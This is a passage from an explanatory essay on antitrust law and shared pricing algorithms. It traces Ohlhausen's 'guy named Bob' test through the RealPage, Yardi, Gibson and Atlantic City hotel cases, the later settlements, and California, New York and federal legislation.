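Ohlhausen's second case is the outside vendor whose algorithm sets prices for a whole industry, which she called a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. She asked her audience to imagine "a guy named Bob" in the algorithm's place, collecting confidential pricing strategies from everyone in a market and telling them all what to charge. If that isn't all right for Bob, she said, it "probably isn't ok for an algorithm to do it either".

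Under Ohlhausen's test, what is wrong for Bob is probably wrong for software, but the test leaves open whether software may do everything that Bob may do. She took up that second question in her conclusion, where she cautiously predicted that using algorithms in ways that respect traditional antitrust norms is "unlikely to create novel liability scenarios". She also restated the first claim there more firmly, without the "probably", saying that using an algorithm "will not magically transform" unlawful conduct into lawful conduct.

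She did not explain why she included it. One possible reason is that a program can be built to keep each client's information separate, whereas Bob cannot forget what the last client told him. An arrangement that would be suspicious with a human adviser might therefore be harmless with software.

The second claim is weaker for a different reason. Replacing the software with Bob leaves out the software's speed and scale. These don't matter under the per se rule, which disregards effects, but a court applying the rule of reason needs to examine them. A Bob who telephones thirty landlords once a month may have no noticeable effect on rents, while software that reprices thousands of apartments every night may have a large one.

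The test also depends on knowing whether Bob acted legally. That usually turns on whether the competitors agreed among themselves (the "rim" of the conspiracy), which Ohlhausen's question leaves out. Suppose Bob tells every hotel owner in a town that he will set their prices only if all the others sign up, and they all accept on that basis. They have joined a conspiracy, even if they never meet. In the 2015 *Apple* case, which the agencies cited in their OECD note, an appeals court condemned a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers that Apple had arranged partly through separate contracts with each of them.

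Suppose instead that each owner hires Bob for his reputation and doesn't know who his other clients are, while Bob quietly uses what he learns from one to advise the next. Prices may rise just as much, but the owners have no common understanding and so no agreement with one another. Both stories fit the question Ohlhausen put to her audience.

Ohlhausen had been more careful a few sentences earlier, when she said that competitors may not exchange sensitive information "in an effort to stabilize or control industry pricing". She left out that effort when she turned the rule into a question about Bob. The later cases over rents and hotel rooms, *RealPage*, *Yardi* and *Gibson*, depended largely on whether the competitors had made such an effort.

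Baer treated the airline case as an example of this second kind, with the publishing company as the hub. That reading is reasonable, and the case shows what a rim can look like. The airlines owned the system jointly, so each knew that its rivals were using it. Customers who buy software from an independent vendor may not know whether their rivals use it.

### Who uses the test, and for what

The speech soon reached readers outside the profession. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2017), which the economist Timothy Taylor posted on Conversable Economist before the end of May, called the test the "guy named Bob" rule. Taylor also wrote that the authorities and courts had "no trouble" with the airline case, which is slightly stronger than Ohlhausen's "little trouble".

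Officials also made the argument without using the Bob test. At an FTC hearing on algorithms in November 2018, Hoffman (2018), then director of the agency's Bureau of Competition, pointed to the agencies' OECD paper for an overview of the subject. Baer called Ohlhausen's speech thoughtful in a footnote but quoted the Justice Department's version of the reasoning instead: "Automating an anticompetitive scheme does not make it less anticompetitive."

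Baer agreed with that sentence but said his "big worry" was programs that learn by themselves to stop discounting. He wanted the agencies to persuade courts to infer an agreement when competitors widely adopt algorithms that are likely to harm competition. He also suggested that Congress hold firms responsible if they knew, or should have known, that their software would lead to tacit collusion. Both proposals go well beyond the Bob test, which leaves existing law unchanged.

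On 1 March 2024, FTC staff used the same reasoning to warn businesses, in a post about a brief that the FTC and the Justice Department had filed in the *Yardi* case. Their guideline was that a company's algorithm may not do anything that would be "illegal if done by a real person", without Ohlhausen's "probably". But their example included the agreement that Ohlhausen had left out, describing competitors who use an "agreed upon, shared algorithm".

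Defense lawyers use the comparison for the opposite purpose. In their 2024 chapter, Ohlhausen and colleagues, whose firm represented a defendant in *RealPage*, called the test a "widely cited standard" and restated it as "wouldn't this be fine if a human did it?" This version repeats the second claim of the 2017 speech but omits its caution. An enforcer can cite the test to argue that software does not excuse a cartel, and a defendant can cite it to argue that software does not make ordinary business advice illegal. Both arguments can be correct, so the test does not settle a case in which the parties dispute whether the clients had an agreement.

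By the fall of 2025, a firmer sentence had appeared in print as a direct quotation from Ohlhausen: "If Bob can't do it, then neither can your algorithm." The speech does not contain that sentence. It is a reasonable paraphrase of her conclusion, but its wording is closer to the FTC staff post than to anything she said in 2017.

No court opinion appears to cite the speech by name. Ohlhausen and colleagues wrote that courts were following the test, but this is true only in the loose sense that judges also compare software with people. The trial judge in *Gibson*, for example, compared the hotels' pricing software to a lawyer who gets better with experience.

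## What courts, enforcers and legislators did with shared pricing software

Ohlhausen returned to the Bob test in 2024 with Taylor Owings and Cora Allen, her colleagues at the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati. *What About Bob?* advises businesses to ask three questions about a pricing algorithm: whether its users keep discretion over prices, whether it uses non-public data, and whether it can manipulate market conditions to learn from the results. A footnote discloses their firm's role in *RealPage*, one of the main cases discussed.

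In their 2024 version of the test, the three lawyers assured businesses that what is fine for a human is fine for software. They did not rely on the test completely, and also told businesses to check whether a tool does something that no human could do, however diligent. The reworded test cannot settle such a case, because there is no human conduct to compare the tool with.

They called discretion "arguably the greatest risk factor". They suggested that a software recommendation resembles a manufacturer's suggested retail price, which a dealer may lawfully decide to follow. The comparison is weaker when the software draws on rivals' confidential data, since a manufacturer can suggest a price without knowing what any dealer plans to charge. They did not say whether it would count as an exchange of information if software used several competitors' confidential records only to detect falling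 demand and ignored what those competitors intended to charge.

### The melting pot

RealPage sells software that recommends rents for individual apartments. Renters began suing the company and its clients in October 2022. When the federal court in Nashville decided *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (2023), it had to assume that the renters' allegations were true and ask whether they described a plausible conspiracy.

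According to the complaint, landlords gave RealPage their confidential rent and vacancy data, and the software used it to price rivals' apartments as well as their own. Each client could see a "peer list" of the competitors whose data affected its rents, and could ask RealPage to add names. Clients accepted 80–90% of the recommendations, and RealPage's advisers challenged those who overrode them. The renters also claimed that landlords had stopped cutting rents to fill empty apartments. In Atlanta, vacancy rates explained 83% of the variation in rents from 2011 to 2016, but only 19.3% from 2016 to 2022.

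Judge Waverly Crenshaw found it plausible, based on the exchange of data, that the landlords had a common understanding, the rim of the conspiracy. A landlord that gives its confidential data to a service that prices its rivals' apartments gains from doing so only if the rivals give up theirs. Graphs of rising rents did not persuade Crenshaw, who noted that rents would have risen in a competitive market too. He distinguished the case from an early version of *Gibson*, in which hotel guests had not clearly alleged that the software mixed rivals' data, whereas RealPage's software allegedly used a "melting pot" of it.

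The statement above that no court opinion cites the speech is wrong. Judge Crenshaw quoted the Bob test in full, taking it from the renters' complaint. He then wrote that Ohlhausen had explained that the landlords' knowledge of how RealPage would use their information was circumstantial evidence of a conspiracy. She had not explained that. Crenshaw himself supplied the missing "rim", the agreement among the landlords, and credited it to her. Ohlhausen and colleagues discussed the opinion at length in 2024 but did not mention that the court had used the test against the defendants.

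Crenshaw let the main claim proceed only under the rule of reason. Landlords overrode 10–20% of the recommendations, and nobody could expel or punish them for doing so. They had also signed up at different times, and courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to a new way of doing business. The comparison with Bob helped the renters show an agreement, but they would still have had to prove that the agreement harmed competition.

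### Freedom to deviate

The Justice Department had asked Crenshaw to go further. It filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view of the law in a case it is not a party to. The department argued that competitors who jointly delegate their pricing to one algorithm can violate the per se rule even if they are free to deviate from its recommendations. The department and the FTC made the same argument together in *Duffy v. Yardi*, another rent case, in March 2024. The agencies relied on older cases in which competitors broke the law by agreeing on list prices even though they could give discounts.

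Suppose competition would produce a rent of $1,500, but every landlord in a town agrees to start from the software's figure of $1,650. If each then takes off $50, tenants still pay $100 too much. The agencies are right that the freedom to discount does not excuse such an agreement. But a plaintiff must first prove that the landlords made one, and their discretion is better treated as evidence on that question. If landlords routinely ignore the software, it is hard to believe that they agreed to follow it.

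On 4 December 2024 Judge Robert Lasnik of the federal court in Seattle allowed *Duffy* to proceed without proof that Yardi's recommendations were binding. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) described the ruling as a departure from all earlier decisions on algorithmic collusion, because Lasnik treated the claim as per se price fixing. MLex's *Yardi, multifamily property managers fail to get US antitrust claims dismissed* (2024) quotes his view that using Yardi as an intermediary "does not preclude the existence of an agreement or change its unlawful nature". This reasoning matches the Bob test, except that it refers to an agreement, which the test does not mention.

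Judge Lasnik read the complaint as alleging that landlords had agreed to charge the rents that Yardi calculated, as well as exchanging information. Morgan Lewis' *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024) objected that courts judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, which is true of an exchange by itself. Under his ruling, the landlords could still win by proving that they gave Yardi no confidential information, or that they ignored its recommendations too often for an agreement to be likely.

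A similar claim failed on the facts in a California state court in October 2025, when the court granted Yardi and two other defendants summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in *Mach v. Yardi*. Inside Class Actions called it the first summary judgment decision on algorithmic price fixing and reported that the court relied on "critical" evidence that Yardi had produced. In its own account of the ruling, Yardi (2025) said that its software "does not, and by design cannot" use any client's confidential pricing information in its recommendations. *Mach* suggests that a case can depend on whether the software can keep clients' information separate, which a human Bob cannot do.

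The California decision does not bind Lasnik, who is applying federal law. Yardi also requested summary judgment in *Duffy*, and the renters were opposing it in March 2026, according to Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*. Later that month Lasnik dismissed the claims against landlords with no relevant ties to Washington State because he lacked jurisdiction, not because they had shown that they set rents independently.

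### The same software in two casino cities

The hotel cases concern software now owned by Cendyn. In *Gibson*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip argued that the software improved over time by learning from all its clients. They did not allege that it used one hotel's confidential data to advise another directly. The trial judge adopted the defense's analogy to a lawyer, who also learns from each client's confidential affairs. Later clients benefit from that experience, but this does not mean they have made an agreement with the earlier ones.

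The analogy is sound for deciding whether there was an agreement but less helpful for assessing harm. A lawyer's experience does not usually help competing clients charge the public more, but pricing software that has learned from every hotel in a city might.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the dismissal in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* on 15 August 2025. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and argued only that Cendyn's separate contracts with each hotel together restrained trade. The court compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, who can raise a hotel's profits without being part of the supply chain for its rooms. It also imagined a market-research firm telling several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for a later checkout, but they would have as much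 reason to compete as before.

The two comparisons do not conflict, because the market-research firm studies customers, while Ohlhausen's Bob collects competitors' pricing strategies. In footnotes, the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might have been different if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information. It also agreed with the government that if hotels had agreed to follow the recommendations, it would be no defense that the recommendations were non-binding. It left open whether a firm restrains trade by independently giving a third party binding control of its prices.

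Guests in Atlantic City sued over the same software. A trial judge dismissed their complaint in September 2024, finding it much like the Las Vegas complaint. The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026 in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). It was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

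These guests did allege that the software processed each hotel's confidential data along with its rivals', and that each hotel knew the others were contributing data and would not undercut it. Hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. Cendyn allegedly told them to override the software only in "need and extreme circumstances", and scored them on how often they did so. The hotels had adopted the software over 14 years, but the court did not think this mattered, because the guests were complaining about how the hotels used it from 2018 onward.

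The court gave particular weight to the fact that casino-hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, since guests also gamble. Yet in 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Judge McKee wrote that the court could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels' confidence that rivals would not undercut them. That goes too far. Those figures imply about 19% more revenue from rooms, and consumer prices rose more than 14% over the same period. Software that independently advised each hotel to favor price over occupancy might have produced a similar pattern. Collusion is still a plausible explanation, which is all the guests needed to show at this stage.

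The Third Circuit quoted the speech twice. Early in the opinion, it cited Ohlhausen's remark that there is nothing inherently wrong with using algorithms in business. In its conclusion, it quoted the Bob test and found the claim plausible "even though the alleged hub is named 'Rainmaker' rather than 'Bob.'" The court had already identified allegations that supplied the rim, an agreement among the competitors, so it used the test to explain its conclusion, not to replace the need for an agreement. A think tank had also asked whether gas stations would break the law by using the same spreadsheet formulas, and the court indicated that they would not if each used its spreadsheet independently.

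Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the appeals courts that could lead to Supreme Court review. The Supreme Court had declined to hear *Gibson* on 20 April 2026. The conflict is smaller than the opposite results suggest, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped the kind of claim that succeeded in the Third Circuit and had not alleged that Cendyn pooled data. But the plaintiffs in both cases were describing the same product. Now that the Atlantic City case is back in the trial court, the evidence may show, as it did in *Mach*, that the software does not work as alleged.

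### Settlements and warnings

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, as the chapter by Ohlhausen and colleagues was going to print. Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, settled with the department a year later. Greystar agreed not to use software that relies on competitors' confidential data, share such data with competitors, or attend meetings that RealPage hosts for competing landlords.

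RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' non-public data when recommending rents. The company may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also redesign features that limited rent reductions and accept a court-appointed monitor. Like the airlines' settlement, this one limits the exchange of information but does not set prices.

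The renters' own case ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million, which the court had approved by mid-October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several states are still pursuing claims against RealPage and have rejected its argument that the federal settlement leaves them nothing to sue over, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia's lawsuit was due to go to trial on 29 March 2027, but the judge has canceled that date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). The settlements have changed how RealPage may operate, but they set no precedent on whether its earlier methods were illegal.

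Businesses also lack current federal guidance. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into what should replace them. New guidelines could explain when rivals may use the same pricing software, which the Bob test doesn't settle. In May 2026 the Justice Department warned of criminal cases over algorithmic pricing. The poster prosecutions show that the department can win such a case when the sellers have talked to each other. A case built on data-sharing and high acceptance rates would be much harder to win, because prosecutors must prove the agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

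### Laws written for algorithms

Legislators have been less willing than Ohlhausen to rely on existing law. California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using one as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal. It goes beyond existing law by barring users and distributors of such an algorithm from coercing another business into adopting its recommended price.

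AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California's antitrust law. The plaintiff must describe a plausible conspiracy, but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Crenshaw had already applied much the same standard to the renters in *RealPage* under federal law. Supporters of such a rule can cite the Third Circuit's observation that plaintiffs cannot explain how proprietary software works before they can examine it. Critics worry that the law is too broad, since its definition of a common pricing algorithm does not exclude software that uses public data. A shop that uses popular software to check its rivals' advertised prices could face an expensive lawsuit, even if it would eventually win.

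New York adopted a stricter rule for rental housing. Since 15 December 2025, its law has barred landlords from setting rents with software that collects rental data from several owners and recommends what to charge. A tenant or prosecutor does not need to prove that the landlords agreed with one another. The law therefore covers a case that Section 1 does not reach, in which the clients of a shared adviser, like Ohlhausen's hypothetical Bob, have never heard of one another. But it may also stop landlords from using harmless software. The Ninth Circuit warned in *Gibson* that a rule against sharing a service provider could push businesses toward an inferior one and weaken competition. RealPage challenged the New York law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it violates the company's freedom of speech.

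The federal Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act falls between these approaches. It would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data, and in some cases courts would presume that firms sharing such an algorithm had an agreement unless the firms disproved it. That would have helped the renters in *RealPage*, who had to rely on circumstantial evidence that the landlords had agreed with one another. It would have done little for the guests in *Gibson*, who did not allege that the software pooled data. The presumption is easier to justify when firms know they are exchanging secrets than when a firm did not know what its vendor did with the data. Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in 2024 and again in January 2025. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.
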